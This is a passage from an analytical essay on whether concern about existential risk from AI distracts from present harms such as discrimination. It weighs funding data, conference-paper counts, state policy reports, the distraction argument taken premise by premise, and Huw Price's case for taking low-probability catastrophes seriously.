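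They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would reduce AI risks generally. That is almost the opposite of what the critics fear, since people worried about extinction would be drawing attention to present harms. A critic could still object that these campaigners would be using those harms as a means to something else.

### Whether institutions have shifted

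Existential risk has gained money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of the case for existential risk, cites the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and California's SB 1047. None of these examples shows where the money or attention would otherwise have gone.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the risks governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the problems described into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation, exploited labour and environmental damage. They say the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI gave priority to speculative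 catastrophes instead.

Their review shows that researchers wrote plenty about present harms. There is much less evidence for the other half of the argument, which concerns governments, because they did not systematically analyse what the summit or the G7 did, or compare it with earlier policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is a fair explanation of one summit's focus, but discrimination and exploited labour also cross borders.

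Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms were losing attention or funding. Public searches for AI ethics organizations had mostly held steady or risen after the extinction warnings of that spring, and well-known critics of AI companies were gaining followers faster. Funding had also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $110,000 a year to about $440,000.

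These figures make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely. They can't rule out a slower loss, because they cover only a few months and foundations often take that long to decide on a grant. Interest in AI generally was also rising after ChatGPT, so support for work on present harms could have grown and still been lower than it would have been without the warnings. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, acknowledged that each piece of evidence was weak on its own.

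In a more recent study covering a longer period, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. AI ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, increased from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5% of the total to 6%. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, and safety had overtaken it.

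Most of the growth in "safety" research was on topics other than catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. The conference papers are therefore poor evidence that research on existential risk has displaced research on ethics. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), also found that safety research covers much more than existential risk.

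They do support a different complaint. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Just eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions normally put social bias under ethics. But the classification also recorded each summary's wording separately, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem. Silva concludes that whether a harm counts as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is.

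The two groups of researchers also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. This could mean that safety has mostly attracted new people instead of taking them from ethics, or that the two fields compete for the same students and grants. Co-authorship data can't distinguish between these explanations. Publication counts don't measure funding either. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on algorithmic bias with speculative work on robot rights, and finds similar numbers of publications but large differences in funding and policy influence.

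American state governments show little sign that existential risk has distracted them from present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Of these, 61% mentioned discrimination or toxic content and 44% mentioned misinformation. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, and fewer than one in five mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The committees wrote in more depth about AI's benefits than about its risks, so enthusiasm for AI was more likely to distract them from present harms than fear of extinction was. Committee reports are only advice, though, and national governments may have different priorities.

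The critics have a stronger case about the companies' own safety policies. Silva notes that most frameworks published by leading developers require action on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not on discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company could still deal with discrimination elsewhere, and *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies prioritize harms such as hate speech because the law requires them to. But a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger the safeguards in most of these frameworks.

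### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from opinion pieces and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
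2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so their rebuttals deserve the same scrutiny as the argument.

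Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear. That is the simpler explanation, and Marcus offers no evidence that warnings bring in extra money. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September scare, whereas they should have risen if warnings attract investment. A few days of share prices can't refute a claim about a decade, but comparing investment after many separate warnings could test it.

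**Executives.** Many signatories of the 2023 statement came from outside the industry, and executives had money and access long before anyone discussed extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down their dangers. These points only partly rebut the claim that the warnings give executives influence, because executives may owe their power to wealth and still gain a larger audience by warning of extinction. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the public assumes the people building AI must know best. But Amodei's proposals for binding laws fit poorly with the idea that executives use the warnings to argue for self-regulation.

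Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies steered discussion towards future risks. They point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in 2024. This rebuttal is now out of date, since three of the industry's most prominent leaders warned about the future in September 2026. Whether they did so to avoid other subjects is unknown. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) suggests a test of sincerity: executives who think their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. Few would pass. An executive might answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, but this answer doesn't show sincerity, because an insincere executive would give it too.

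**Laws.** In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples are also dated, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk. But these laws count against Nature's prediction that doomsday talk would weaken the case for regulation, and nothing suggests that legislators dropped bills on present harms to pass them.

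Swoboda and colleagues make their best point about the second premise. Even if all four effects were real, present harms would get less attention or money only if the total were fixed, and concern about one danger from AI sometimes leads people to examine others more closely. The same inspectors could check a model for both bias and dangerous capabilities. But Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are likely. Someone worried about present harms might spend a budget on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

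Their rebuttals show only that the critics have not proved their case. Concern about existential risk could still distract from present harms. Critics could also drop the claims about motives and investment and still argue that leading AI companies define safety too narrowly, and Silva's evidence would support that argument.

### Whether existential risk deserves the attention

Nature's editors also called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price objects to this in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). His title is a slogan for the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

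Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the seals in its rockets could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species.

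So the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. People who want to take the risk seriously need to show only that it isn't negligible, while people who want to dismiss it must be almost certain that there won't be a catastrophe. Hospitals use the same reasoning when they treat chest pain as a possible heart attack, even though many cases turn out to be harmless. Price thinks Nature could not have had the expertise to be that certain, given that leading AI scientists disagreed.

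Price answers two objections. One is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people managing risks often have to work with rough expert judgments. The other is that the rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough outcome, however unlikely, as with Bostrom's mugger. Price accepts that this is a general problem but says the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are nowhere near that small.

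This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses existential risk, but it doesn't refute the claim about distraction. A danger can deserve serious attention and still get too much of it. Mollick accepts that the danger is worth worrying about and objects only to its share of the debate. Price's rule sets a minimum, so it gives him no reason to change his mind.

Price himself wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking extinction seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Accumulative risk gives the two camps another reason to cooperate, because some present harms could contribute to a later catastrophe.

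Even if the two sides cooperated, funders who disagree about the chance of extinction would still divide the same budget differently, and each might call the other's choice a distraction. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, and that both sides would do better to discuss how large the risks are.
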